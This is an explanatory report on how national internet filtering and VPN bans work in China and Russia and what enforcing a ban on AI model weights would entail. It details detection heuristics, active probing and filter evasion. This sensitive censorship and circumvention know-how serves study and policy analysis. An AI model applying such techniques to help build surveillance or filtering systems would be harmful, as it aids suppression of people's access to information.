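# National Internet Filtering and VPN Bans: How They Work, What They Cost, What Gets Through, and What a Ban on AI Model Weights Would Need

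## What is national internet filtering, and what would a ban on AI model weights be?

National filtering is the inspection and blocking of internet traffic across a whole country, by or for the state. China, Russia and Iran run extensive filtering systems. *RFC 9505* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues), a survey of censorship techniques for protocol engineers, calls China's system, the Great Firewall, the largest in the world. Democracies also filter, on a smaller scale. The survey lists fourteen European countries that block child abuse material and eighteen that block online gambling sites. The stated purposes include child protection, copyright, public order and national security. Critics say that blocking suppresses legitimate speech and breaks lawful services.

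A weight ban would be a law against distributing, downloading or holding the weights of certain AI models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in a file, often hundreds of gigabytes or more, and anyone with the file can run the model on suitable hardware. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. In November 2026 officials in Washington were discussing a much milder measure, a rule requiring US companies to publicly disclose their use of Chinese AI models, according to a Reuters story, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). How far a ban would have to go depends first on how the internet carries a file and where a state can step in.

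### One web request, step by step

Hugging Face is the central site where developers publish open models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) puts the number of text-generation models there at more than 200,000.

A browser finds a website's numerical IP address by sending the site's name to the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, usually through the internet provider's server. A censor can order the provider to return a wrong answer or none. A censor who controls the network can also watch for these queries and send a forged reply that arrives before the real one. Both methods are easy to evade, because users can switch to a DNS server abroad, and newer software encrypts the query.

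The browser then sends packets of data to the address. Each packet carries its destination unencrypted so that routers can deliver it, and a censor can have the routers drop every packet bound for a listed address. Hall and colleagues consider this extremely effective, because the user can then reach the site only by relaying traffic through another machine. But the method is crude, since unrelated sites often share one address. A big service may also use thousands of addresses, and a router's table has room for a few thousand blocked addresses at most.

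The browser and server then agree on encryption keys through a protocol called TLS, after which outsiders cannot read what passes between them. But the browser sends its first message before any keys exist, and that message normally contains the site's name in plain text, because a server that hosts many sites at one address has to know which site's certificate to present. A censor can read the name and cut the connection, either by dropping packets or by injecting a forged message that makes both ends close it. Hall and colleagues name eight governments that filter widely on this name, including South Korea's.

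*RFC 9849*, by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, specifies a way to hide the site name by encrypting the first message of a connection. It describes the plain-text name as perhaps the most sensitive information that the current version of TLS leaves unencrypted. According to the RFC, an unencrypted DNS query or a telltale IP address can still reveal the site. A state can also block every connection that hides its site name, whatever the destination, as China did in 2020 with connections using an earlier design. This inevitably blocks innocent traffic too, so it does the state the least harm while few people use the feature.

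Once the connection is running, its content is hidden, but some information about it is still visible. *Choosing the VPN That's Right for You*, a guide from the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, explains that anyone along the path can still see the domain name, the time of the visit and the sizes of the files that pass. A download of several hundred gigabytes therefore stands out, though so does a large backup. Because the individual page stays hidden, a censor can tell that a user is on Hugging Face but not which model the user is looking at, and so cannot block just one model in transit. The censor must either block the whole site or get the site to remove the model. China once dropped all traffic to GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, for three days because of a single repository.

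Even reading the site name counts as deep packet inspection, which means examining the content and pattern of traffic, beyond its address, to decide whether to block it. It is among the most expensive methods, and operators usually run it on a copy of the traffic to avoid slowing the original. Equipment at a country's international gateways can control traffic that crosses the border, but it misses traffic between two users inside the country. Internet providers can see both kinds, and a government can easily list them and give them orders.

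### What a VPN hides and what it leaves visible

A VPN, or virtual private network, is an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere that hides which sites the user visits. The user's internet provider carries a single stream to that server, which unpacks each request and sends it on. The DNS query, destination address and site name all travel inside the stream, so a censor between the user and the VPN server cannot use them to block sites. The VPN company can see them instead. According to a page from Coastal Carolina University, this shifts the privacy threat from the internet provider to the VPN service.

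The provider can still see that the user is connected to a VPN. Xue, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *OpenVPN is Open to VPN Fingerprinting*, measured how reliably a network operator could detect OpenVPN, the most popular protocol among commercial VPN services. They worked inside a regional internet provider with about a million users. One machine checked the opening exchange of each connection for byte patterns and packet sizes typical of OpenVPN. A second machine then contacted each suspected server and tested how it responded. The system identified 1,718 of 2,000 test connections. It also identified 34 of 41 "obfuscated" configurations, which VPN companies sell as hard or impossible to detect. Over eight days of live traffic, at roughly two billion connections a day, it flagged 3,638 connections as OpenVPN, and the researchers found supporting evidence for all but 393.

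So detecting ordinary commercial VPNs takes few resources and rarely flags other traffic by mistake. But the result covers only one protocol, and the researchers calibrated the system on traffic from 2021. Some circumvention tools (VPNs, proxies and similar software that people use to get around blocking) disguise their traffic much better, and Xue and colleagues single out the Tor network, which relays traffic through several volunteer servers. A state that detects a VPN must also decide what to do with it. Companies use VPNs to connect travelling staff to office systems, so a state that bans them has to sort the permitted ones from the rest or accept the damage to business.

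### Blocklists, allowlists and leakage

Most filtering uses a blocklist, which permits everything except what is listed, so a new website or unfamiliar protocol gets through until somebody notices it and adds it to the list. An allowlist permits only what is listed, so anything new is blocked until somebody approves it.

Both produce errors. Overblocking is the blocking of lawful sites or services by accident or as a side effect. Internet Society's *Perspectives on Internet Content Blocking* (2025) gives the example of a server that hosts a pirate streaming site and a small online shop at the same IP address, so that an order against the first also blocks the second. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues, 2025) calls the opposite error underblocking, where the filter misses things the censor wanted to stop. The survey adds that inspection takes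 money and computing power, so a censor may be unable to examine every connection closely and often runs a quick check on everything and a slow one on whatever looks suspicious.

Leakage is the banned material that gets through. People measure it either by the share of people who reach the material or by whether anyone can reach it, and the two measures are easy to confuse. A government that keeps nineteen out of twenty citizens off a foreign social network has largely succeeded, because a network that few people use has little influence. A ban on a file can fail even if it stops the same share of people, because anyone who gets the file can copy it for the others.

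### A file and a service

Social networks, search engines and chatbots on company websites are services that need a working connection every time someone uses them. A censor can therefore block each visit, and a new block ends most use the day it starts. Model weights need to cross the border only once. After that, the holder can run the model offline, copy it to a drive and give it to someone else, all without sending anything through a network filter. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button", because people can copy and pass on published weights indefinitely.

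Users can also change the file by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new data. This can remove the safeguards its developer built in. It also produces a different file, which would not match a list of exact digital fingerprints of banned files. Licence terms do little to stop a determined user. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used models from the US company Meta, although Meta's licence prohibited military use.

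Offline use makes it hard even to know who has a model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track. The companies it studied include Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor, which use such models for customer assistance, coding and inventory (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*).

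A state could still control model weights to some extent. The largest models need hardware that few households own, so people without it have to use someone else's copy over the internet, and a state can block that service. This doesn't work for smaller models that people can run on their own computers. Among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in mid-2025, some were about 400 times larger than others.

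### The steps of control, from mildest to most intrusive

The mildest way to enforce a weight ban is to restrict developers before release. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, lists options including a prohibition on wide distribution, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, and staged release, which widens access as the developer learns more about the risks. Such rules apply directly to a small number of companies and take effect before any copies are in circulation. Supporters think they could keep dangerous capabilities, in biology for instance, away from people who would misuse them. Opponents expect less outside scrutiny of models, slower safety research and a shift of investment to countries with looser rules, and some argue that the US Constitution protects the publication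 of weights as speech. Foreign developers are a large gap, and NTIA acknowledges that if other countries able to build such models do not restrict them, the risks will persist whatever the United States does.

Authorities can next act against the file's distributors. They can order hosting sites to delete it, order app stores to drop software that fetches it, and seize servers or domain names within their reach. The Internet Society, a non-profit that advises governments against blocking, considers removal at the source the least damaging approach and the more effective one. Removal works only where the host's government cooperates.

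If that government does not act, the state can order its internet providers to block the site. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, supports blocking pirate sites because US law can reach those at home, but foreign ones remain "only a 'click away'" from American users. The Internet Society objects that the material stays online, that determined people can reach it through a VPN or another DNS server, and that its publisher can move it to a new address.

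VPN restrictions partly counter that last form of evasion. A government may start by having VPN apps removed from stores or by making VPN providers apply the national blocklist. A stricter government detects VPN traffic on the network and blocks it. Allowlists go further by requiring some form of prior approval for every connection. The most extreme measure is full disconnection from the outside world. Hall and colleagues say that nothing works better than disconnection at stopping information from spreading, but that governments seldom keep it up for long.

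The last step is inspecting devices, through compulsory software on phones and computers or through searches. Network measures cannot find a copy that is already on a disk or that arrived on a drive in someone's luggage. Hall and colleagues doubt that compulsory software scales and expect users to get around it unless it is installed before sale and hard to alter. The ranking assumes that a measure applies to everybody, so it doesn't cover a police search of one suspect's computer under a warrant, which intrudes far less on the public than a VPN ban.

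National filtering with a VPN ban is among the broadest forms of control, both in whom it affects and in what it targets. Controls on developers bind a few firms, and site blocking affects everyone but only for the sites on the list. A VPN ban forbids private routes to any site, and to enforce it a state has to examine the whole country's traffic for connections it cannot read, most of which have nothing to do with the banned material.

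States can tighten their filtering in stages. In March 2014 Turkey blocked Twitter and YouTube through DNS, but people got around the block so easily that Twitter grew more popular. In response, Turkish providers also blocked IP addresses, and eventually they hijacked all requests to the foreign DNS servers of Google and Level 3. This is a small example of the enforcement-need slope, in which people evade a lightly enforced ban and the evasion becomes the argument for more intrusive enforcement.

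A weight ban could set off the same process. If its aim is to keep companies and ordinary users away from certain models, the milder steps may be enough. Strict enforcement, which aims to stop determined people as well, is much harder because a single successful download can supply any number of copies. A government that wants strict enforcement has to know whether it requires the most severe measures in this range, and whether those measures work in the countries that have adopted them.

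## How does China's Great Firewall block sites and VPNs?

The Great Firewall, conceived in the late 1990s, is a set of devices attached to the networks that carry traffic across China's border. *The Locknet* (Batke and Edelson, 2025), a study for the online magazine ChinaFile, describes hundreds or perhaps thousands of devices from several manufacturers, which engineers have pieced together over the years. Most of what outsiders know comes from experiments in which researchers send test traffic across the border and compare what leaves one end with what arrives at the other. Since September 2025, they have also had a large leak of internal files.

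### False answers to name lookups

The firewall's least resource-intensive method is to send forged replies to DNS queries. Its devices at the border are closer to users than foreign DNS servers are, so the forgeries arrive first. *Measuring the Great Firewall's Multi-layered Web Filtering Apparatus* (Hoang and Feamster, 2024) reports that monitoring found an average of 247,000 domains (registered site names, such as example.com) blocked this way each month.

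The devices forge DNS answers even when someone sends a query to an address with no DNS server. This helps researchers, because any reply to such a query proves censorship. The blocking rules have sometimes been too broad. One pattern meant for the Tor Project's site also matched the unrelated mentorproject.org, though the operators later narrowed it.

### Blocking addresses

The firewall also blocks IP addresses, which stops users who get the correct address some other way. Wendzel and colleagues point out that an address filter has to sit directly on the traffic's path, while some other kinds of interference can work without being on it. Address blocking does the least collateral damage against a foreign company that runs on its own address ranges, such as Google, or against a private proxy, a server that relays traffic for its users and often hosts nothing else. Proxies are hard to find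 because their operators can rent a new address in minutes, and much of the firewall's more elaborate machinery exists to find them.

### Cutting connections by site name

Even when a connection reaches the right address, the firewall can cut it based on the site's name. One filter checks unencrypted HTTP traffic, and another checks the plain-text name at the start of an encrypted (TLS) connection. Both cut connections by sending forged "reset" packets to the two ends.

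Hoang and Feamster measured both filters from February 2022 to September 2023. They sent packets carrying 1.02 billion site names from outside China to machines they controlled inside it and recorded which names triggered forged resets. The HTTP filter blocked an average of 528,000 domains a month, and the filter for encrypted pages blocked only 24,000. Hoang and Feamster attribute the gap to the extra work a device must do to parse TLS messages, and suggest that the operators reserve the second filter for high-priority sites. The lists also differ, so a site missing from one may be on another.

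Tests from abroad missed some of the blocking. About 1,000 domains, including the Tor Project's, triggered the filter on encrypted traffic only when the connection started inside China. The devices then dropped all traffic between the two machines on that channel for up to 350 seconds. This can mislead automated evasion software that treats the absence of forged resets as success.

QUIC, a newer protocol that many large websites use alongside TLS over ordinary connections, encrypts even its first packet, but anyone who sees that packet can work out the key from it. Zohaib and colleagues found in *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China* (2025) that since April 2024 the firewall has decrypted these packets on a large scale, read the site name and checked it against a separate blocklist. The decryption takes so much computing power that the blocking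 became less effective under moderate traffic.

### Traffic that looks fully encrypted

Several circumvention tools popular in China, such as Shadowsocks and VMess, encrypt every byte from the start of the connection, so their traffic looks like random data, with no readable site name or recognisable opening. On 6 November 2021, two days before a plenary meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee, users in China reported that their Shadowsocks and VMess servers had stopped working.

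Wu, Sippe and colleagues (2023), in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, worked out how the firewall was doing this. Over six months they sent specially built packets from rented servers in Beijing to servers in San Francisco and noted which ones led to blocking. They found that the firewall looked only at the first data packet that the user's side sent, and let the connection continue if any of these conditions held:

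- The packet averaged 3.4 or fewer 1-bits per byte, or 4.6 or more. A byte has eight bits, so random data averages four.
- The first six bytes were all printable characters, meaning ordinary letters, digits and punctuation.
- More than half of all the bytes were printable.
- The packet contained an unbroken run of more than 20 printable bytes.
- The opening bytes matched TLS or HTTP.

The firewall let through traffic it recognised as ordinary and blocked the rest, so it didn't need to identify VPNs. This rule is a small allowlist in a system that otherwise uses blocklists, and it did not exempt Chinese text. One experiment sent 256 packets, each repeating a single byte value. Only 40 triggered blocking, and all of them repeated a byte with exactly four 1-bits. The Chrome browser's opening message averaged 1.56 per byte.

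After a hit, the firewall dropped everything the user sent to that server on that channel for two or three minutes. Wu and colleagues ran the same rules on live traffic at the University of Colorado and found that they would have blocked about 0.6% of ordinary connections, which would be a great many across a whole country. The operators seem to have limited this wrongful blocking in two ways. They applied the rules only to certain address ranges, mostly those of popular foreign data centres, where people rent proxy servers. Of the 5.5 million addresses the researchers scanned, 98% were unaffected. Within the affected ranges, the firewall acted on only about 26% of connections. This was still enough to disable a proxy, because a browsing session opens many connections. If each connection has an independent 26% chance of triggering a block, the chance that at least one of ten does so is about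 95%.

The researchers passed their findings to the developers of the main circumvention tools, who began changing their software in January 2022. The changes were reportedly still working in February 2023. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues report that the firewall was still blocking random-looking traffic on 7 March 2023 but had stopped by 15 March, when they retested 142,827 addresses that it had previously affected. The filter had run for about 16 months, and they don't know why it stopped.

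### Probing suspected proxy servers

The firewall can also contact a suspected proxy and test how it responds, a method known as active probing. If the server behaves like a proxy, the censor can block its address with little risk of cutting off an ordinary site.

Researchers noticed such probes as early as August 2011, aimed at foreign servers that people in China were logging in to remotely. In 2012 the firewall was picking out likely Tor connections by the unusual set of encryption methods in their opening message, then probing the servers to confirm. From May 2019 it also probed suspected Shadowsocks servers, which it picked out by the length and randomness of the first packet. Developers responded by changing their servers so that probes got no distinctive reply. Shadowsocks and similar tools with these defences ran unblocked from September 2020 until the new filter arrived in November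 2021.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the 2021 filter depended on probing. In May and June 2022 they repeatedly sent 14 kinds of packet to two American servers, one within the affected address ranges and one outside them. In more than 99% of the tests the firewall blocked the connection without having probed the server first. The few probes that arrived all followed random packets of 200 bytes, not the shorter ones. The filter and the probing system therefore run in parallel, and the probing system also checks packet length. Wu and colleagues suspect that the censors began blocking without probing partly because the defences against probing had become so good.

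### The port 443 block of August 2025

All these methods are designed to spare ordinary traffic, but the firewall can also block it. From 00:34 to 01:48 Beijing time on 20 August 2025, it cut all connections between China and the rest of the world on port 443. A port is a number that tells a computer which program should handle a connection, and encrypted websites normally use 443. Wu (2025), in *Analysis of the GFW's Unconditional Port 443 Block on August 20, 2025*, found that the devices sent forged resets regardless of the site, while other common ports, including 80 for unencrypted pages, kept working.

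The resets did not match the behavior of any known firewall device, so Wu concluded that they came from either new equipment or known equipment in an unusual or misconfigured state. Nobody outside the system knows whether the operators were testing something or made a mistake. Even so, the incident is the clearest evidence that they can stop nearly all encrypted browsing across the border without disconnecting the country.

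### What the Geedge leak added

On 11 September 2025 a hacktivist group published about 600 gigabytes of source code, work logs and internal messages from Geedge Networks and the MESA Lab, which build parts of the firewall. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* describes both. Geedge is a company founded in 2018 whose chief scientist, Fang Binxing, is widely known as the father of the Great Firewall. The MESA Lab is a research group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that supplied many of Geedge's engineers. Lantern's *China (Great Firewall)*, a research database from the makers of a circumvention tool, classes them as core contractors rather than the firewall's operator.

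At first the leak showed what Geedge was selling, but not what China was running. In *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) built and ran a working copy of the company's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway. They found quirks in its behaviour, such as the way it generates random numbers, and then found the same quirks in the live Great Firewall. But according to Cimpanu (2026), in *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*, Geedge's code matches only one of the three known systems that forge DNS answers, so other suppliers or older equipment must account for the rest.

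The code was unimpressive. Parts came from third parties, core components were written in a programming language prone to memory errors, and in one case an update to the database for recognising apps made the main program restart. Ablove and colleagues conclude that the product's complexity makes it harder to evade but harder to maintain. The security company DomainTools, in *Inside the Great Firewall Part 1* (2025), interprets leaked logs as showing that foreign addresses held unfiltered sessions for long periods. This is one vendor's reading, though it fits the uneven enforcement found in the measurement studies.

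The files also show how the contractors find VPNs. One program takes VPN apps apart to extract the addresses they use and their traffic patterns. Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026), in *Geedge Cases*, pulled 6.9 million working domain names out of the leak and tested them from Guangzhou and Nanjing. China blocked 218,339 of them, and 97% of those were missing from the two lists that censorship researchers normally test. A single file of servers belonging to NordVPN, a large commercial VPN service, contained 4,810 blocked names. However, the leak contains few blocklists because Geedge treats those as customer data. A name's presence in the files shows only that the company or a client was interested in it.

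According to Lantern, leaked weekly reports on foreign apps also list the site names seen in QUIC traffic separately from those in other encrypted traffic. This supports the finding that the contractors can read site names in both.

### Who bought the equipment

InterSecLab, a research group that spent months analysing the files, found that Geedge had contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and a fifth country that the group could not identify. Kazakhstan was the first, in 2018. In Pakistan, Geedge took over after the Canadian firm Sandvine left in 2023 and, according to Lantern, apparently reused Sandvine's hardware.

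Geedge employees manage the company's foreign systems remotely from China, and the company shared data on its clients' internet users with students at the MESA Lab, according to InterSecLab findings reported in Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, adds that software updates can give foreign clients features that Geedge first tested inside China. A government can therefore buy much of the technology for inspecting traffic nationally without training its own engineers, but China's system also depends on laws, licences and domestic platforms that it cannot buy.

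### Filters inside the country

Some of China's filtering happens inside the country rather than at the national border. Reports began appearing in August 2023 that Henan, a province of nearly 100 million people, had its own filter. *A Wall Behind A Wall* (Wu, Zohaib and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this with measurements from November 2023 to March 2025. Henan's devices read site names in traffic leaving the province. They were less sophisticated than the national firewall and easier to get around, but they blocked far more sites, at some points ten times as many.

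The leak suggests that Henan is not the only province with its own filtering system. Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System* says that Geedge set up separate provincial systems in Xinjiang, Jiangsu and Fujian, which it describes as a shift from central to tiered control. Global Voices calls the same work testing projects, so some of it may not have gone beyond trials. A leaked document from October 2021 covers a mobile network in the Fujian city of Quanzhou. It lists sites to allow and deny, and the targets include gambling, fraudulent apps and downloads of Android app files.

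Internet companies do some filtering too. Hoang and Feamster found that two large cloud providers, Aliyun and QCloud, inspect requests for sites and redirect them to a warning page if the site lacks the government registration required for hosting in China. Each provider did this to roughly seven million domains. The state-owned operator China Telecom sent some users to a page urging them to install an official anti-fraud app. The domains that triggered this seemed almost random and included baidu.com, the country's main search engine.

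### Gateways, leased lines and platforms

Many of the most effective controls do not inspect traffic. State-owned operators run the few gateways through which international cables reach China, so the government can place its equipment at a few points. The government also decides who may rent a private line across the border. Multinational companies lease these lines to connect their offices, and a 2017 notice from the industry ministry restricts the lines to internal company use.

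Some VPN sellers rent capacity on these lines anyway, because the traffic avoids much of the filtering. In April 2026 the authorities moved to cut off that supply. Lantern, citing Chinese blogs, reports that China Telecom told its Guangdong branch to clean up leased-line services used for circumvention, starting in Guangzhou. Underground proxy sellers, known in slang as airports, said that upstream suppliers cut their lines and often refused refunds, and that authorities sometimes found replacement lines within days. Sellers who had routed many servers through a single entry point inside China lost them all at once. The commercial service LetsVPN left the mainland market the same month, after its engineers had spent 20 days making hourly adjustments. One blogger thought the firewall had begun to recognise the app's opening message, which would mean that the authorities were tightening technical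 blocking while also cutting off leased lines.

Chinese law requires companies that host posts to close and report accounts that spread rumours or "illegal or negative information", according to Batke and Edelson. The same duty applies to foreign companies that host content in China. Platforms can use the moderation tools they already have. An analyst who follows the social network Weibo told Batke and Edelson that it deletes only 2–3% of the posts she monitors, choosing the most sensitive and those attracting the most attention. That figure excludes posts that Weibo stops before they appear. App stores also leave out VPN apps.

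China's real-name registration rules require phone companies, internet providers and social platforms to check a customer's identity before giving service, so the police can usually trace a post or a VPN subscription to a person.

### What the law says about VPNs

A State Council regulation from the 1990s requires all international connections to use channels provided by the state's telecommunications network. Police can warn people who use other routes and fine them up to 15,000 yuan, or roughly $2,100. Actual fines tend to be much smaller. Lantern lists two from April 2026, one of 300 yuan for using LetsVPN to reach foreign platforms and one of 500 yuan for logging in to the messaging app Telegram through another VPN.

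VPN sellers face much heavier penalties. Wu Xiangyang sold VPN access for several years without a licence, and in December 2017 a court in the Guangxi region sentenced him to five and a half years in prison and fined him 500,000 yuan. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes the existing rule as a ban on providing VPNs without approval, so licensed services for businesses remain legal.

The government tightened the wider legal framework on 1 January 2026, when an amended Cybersecurity Law took effect, as Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) reports. The amendment raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan for companies and 1 million yuan for the individuals responsible, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

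On 31 January the Ministry of Public Security published a draft cybercrime law that bears much more directly on VPNs. The Jamestown Foundation notes that Article 14 would forbid anyone to illegally make, sell, provide or use the tools it covers, including circumvention tools. Article 44 would let the authorities block illegal information from abroad and oblige network operators to help. The draft would also prohibit undermining real-name registration, according to LexisNexis' *MPS Seeks Comments on the Law on the Prevention and Control* (2026). Public comment closed on 2 March. In mid-2026 the legislative tracker NPC Observer still listed the law as planned, with no date for a vote, so the older rules remained in force.

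### Beijing's reasons, and how much friction is enough

The government's general justification is cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state may govern the internet within its borders as it governs its territory. Xi Jinping set it out for an international audience at a conference in Wuzhen in 2015. For particular laws, officials point to public order. Caixin's *China Proposes New Law to Dismantle Cybercrime Supply Chains* (2026) presents the draft cybercrime law as a measure against the anonymous SIM cards, bank accounts and internet infrastructure that online fraudsters rely on. Caixin's *China Drafts Sweeping Anti-Cyberbullying Law, Targets Tech Platforms* (2026) describes a separate July draft that would require platforms to watch for cyberbullying and help its victims. Fraud and harassment are real problems that lead many governments to regulate platforms.

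Human Rights Watch replies that the cybercrime draft's blocking provisions violate the right to seek, receive and share information, and that parts of the draft would amount to censorship before publication. A ban on circumvention tools also affects people who have no connection with fraud. Batke and Edelson think China's leaders want to shape what citizens know and think, which goes well beyond fighting crime or even preventing protests.

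The system pursues that aim without trying to catch everything. Batke and Edelson cite repeated findings that between 3% and 25% of sensitive traffic crosses the border even when nobody is trying to evade the filter, partly because the filtering devices are overloaded at busy times. They argue that a tighter filter would cost much more and achieve little, since a slow connection or a missing app puts most people off. Foreign news in a second language also has limited appeal. This reasoning is much weaker for model weights, because they have to get through only once.

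Friction also affects what people are willing to say. Batke and Edelson describe a 2024 study in which researchers interviewed 22 Chinese internet users. All of them said they censored themselves before posting, and many often posted nothing, because they saw no use in speaking.

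## How did Russia go from blocking websites to blocking VPNs?

Russia started with a list of banned websites and no central filter. Under a law in force since November 2012, Roskomnadzor, the state communications regulator, keeps a register of banned sites, and internet providers must block the sites on it. The government passed the law as a child-protection measure. Providers chose their own blocking methods, so a site might open on one network and not on another. *Decentralized Control*, a study of this arrangement, found that cheap off-the-shelf equipment was enough for large-scale censorship.

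In 2015 Roskomnadzor introduced Revizor, a network of sensors that tested whether listed sites opened. If one did, the provider received an automatic fine. *Access Denied* (2026), a history by the late opposition politician Alexei Navalny's foundation, ACF, says that Revizor still serves as a backup when newer equipment fails.

Officials did little about people who got around the blocks. The journalist Maria Kolomychenko writes in *Kremlin Struggles to Solve a VPN Problem of Its Own Making* (2026) that officials expected only a few people to do so, and that for some years they were right.

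### The VPN law of 2017

Copyright holders were among the first to complain about evasion. In February 2016 their association proposed fines for promoting VPNs as a way to reach banned sites. Roskomnadzor wanted to fine only internet providers. Its inspectors had found that several providers' pages notifying customers of a block also explained how to get around it. No separate fine followed, but a 2018 order banned such advice from those pages, according to Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026), a chronology by an independent Russian news outlet.

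A broader law had been in force since 1 November 2017. It required VPN services to block the same sites as Russian providers did, and Roskomnadzor could order providers to block any service that refused. VPNs remained legal, and the law exempted state bodies and companies that needed unrestricted access for technical reasons. Its stated purpose was to stop people from reaching banned material, though evasion was not yet widespread. Roskomnadzor made little use of its power to block VPNs for several years.

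### The failed Telegram block of 2018

A 2016 law required internet companies to give the authorities the means to decrypt messages. The messaging app Telegram refused to hand its keys to the Federal Security Service (FSB), calling the demand a breach of privacy. The government said the FSB needed the keys to prevent extremist attacks. A court ordered a ban, and the blocking began on 16 April 2018.

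Roskomnadzor tried to block Telegram mainly by IP address. It first had providers block Telegram's own addresses. When Telegram moved to rented servers, the regulator blocked hundreds of thousands of addresses in Amazon's cloud and then more than a million in Google's (Meduza, *Russia's federal censor blocks millions of IP addresses in crackdown on Telegram*, 2018). On 20 April 2018, a Russian network operator put the total at 18.858 million (Juri, *Russian government blocked 18mln IPs at 20/04/2018*, 2018). Six days later, The Moscow Times' *Amazon, Google Still Uncooperative in Telegram Ban, Says Russian Regulator* (2018) gave a figure of almost 18 million.

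The blocking disrupted online language schools, car dealerships, the PlayStation Network, Microsoft's app store and the app that controls Ariston water heaters. In early May Roskomnadzor admitted to disrupting 400 websites and unblocked several million Google addresses, while Telegram still worked for most Russians, according to Meduza's *Russia’s federal censor unblocks several million Google IP addresses* (2018). The regulator later unblocked 2.7 million Amazon addresses as well, saying Telegram had stopped using them long before (TASS's *Russian media watchdog unblocks 2.7 mln IP addresses belonging to Amazon*). It formally lifted the ban on Telegram in 2020 and said the app's founder, Pavel Durov, had agreed to cooperate against terrorism and extremism.

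The block on Telegram failed because Telegram could rent new IP addresses faster than the regulator could list them, and each new address belonged to a range that many unrelated customers also used.

### The "sovereign internet" law and TSPU

Vladimir Putin signed the "sovereign internet" law on 1 May 2019, and it took effect that November. Its official purpose was to protect the Russian network from threats to its "stability, security, and integrity". The law set up a control centre under Roskomnadzor that can take over management of the network in an emergency. It also required every internet provider to install TSPU, filtering equipment whose Russian initials stand for "technical means of countering threats". Meduza and ACF both trace the equipment to Russia's failed attempt to block Telegram.

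Roskomnadzor supplies the TSPU boxes free of charge and controls them remotely. The provider supplies space, electricity and access, but cannot switch the box off and is liable for traffic that bypasses it. According to ACF, a fast hardware layer passes or drops the easy cases and sends the rest to slower processors, which reassemble and analyse the traffic. ACF's engineers have also seen the system contact a destination site before deciding whether to let a user through, much like the Great Firewall's probing.

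*TSPU* (Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues, 2022) gave the first detailed measurements of the filtering boxes. The researchers found little or no blocking on servers they rented in Russian data centres, so they tested from home connections in St Petersburg, Moscow and Krasnoyarsk and looked for blocking that was identical at all three providers. The boxes blocked traffic based on the site name in an encrypted connection, the destination's IP address, or the use of QUIC, and acted only on connections that started inside Russia. They also blocked addresses missing from the official register, including that of a Tor server the researchers had run in Paris.

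The researchers located the boxes from abroad by sending harmless packet fragments, which TSPU handles in an unusual way. Of the four million Russian addresses they tested, more than a million, on 650 networks, were behind at least one box. In about 70% of cases, the box was no more than two network steps from the user. The real coverage was probably wider, because some boxes saw only outgoing traffic and the test would have missed them. Roskomnadzor later said that every connection node at the major providers has had TSPU since August 2023.

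Russia first used the system publicly in March 2021, when it slowed Twitter across the country to make the company remove posts. Twitter's domains were not on the register at the time, so the slowdown could not have come from providers enforcing the register themselves. Roskomnadzor confirmed that it had used TSPU.

### Why Russia did not copy China's gateways

Russia's internet grew out of thousands of private providers with their own connections, whereas China's traffic passes through a few state-run gateways. ACF considers a Chinese-style system practically impossible in Russia. Russia therefore put the filter close to users and controlled it centrally.

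Because of where the TSPU boxes sit, they can filter domestic traffic that border equipment misses. In March 2022, for example, TSPU was filtering some domestic QUIC traffic by site name. TSPU also sits directly in the traffic's path, so it drops the offending packet itself. *On Russia's Early Introduction of QUIC SNI Censorship* (Heitmann, Niere et al., 2026) found that China's QUIC filter sits beside the path, so the first packet gets through and blocking starts after a short delay.

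The system's weak point is the number of companies involved. Small operators may avoid installing a TSPU box if they send their traffic through a larger operator that has one. Others let traffic bypass the boxes, either to please customers or through negligence. *Behind the curtain. A comprehensive guide to Russia’s internet censorship in 2026* (2026), by the independent outlet Mediazona, found that magistrates in Moscow and St Petersburg had begun convicting such providers. Roskomnadzor's monitoring centre would open a blocked site, typically YouTube, through the provider's network and check whether the box had recorded the visit. If it hadn't, the provider was fined. A telecoms source told the newspaper Kommersant that blocked sites also sometimes open because the boxes cannot always handle the volume of traffic.

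Russia built this system in less than three years, while the Great Firewall took decades. Xue and colleagues warn that other countries with many private providers could copy it. Their co-author Roya Ensafi named the United States and Portugal as examples in 2019, and said the equipment cost a few thousand dollars apiece (University of Michigan's *How Russia’s online censorship could jeopardize internet freedom worldwide* (2019)). A government with a decentralised internet would therefore not have to rebuild its network to filter it, but it would need the legal power to put its own machines inside private companies.

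### War and the mass market for VPNs

Within weeks of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia blocked Facebook, Twitter and many news sites. Roskomnadzor accused the platforms of restricting Russian media and the news outlets of spreading false information about the army. Instagram and Facebook had millions of ordinary users, so VPNs became a consumer product. Kolomychenko writes that the authorities had accidentally run one of the world's most successful digital literacy campaigns.

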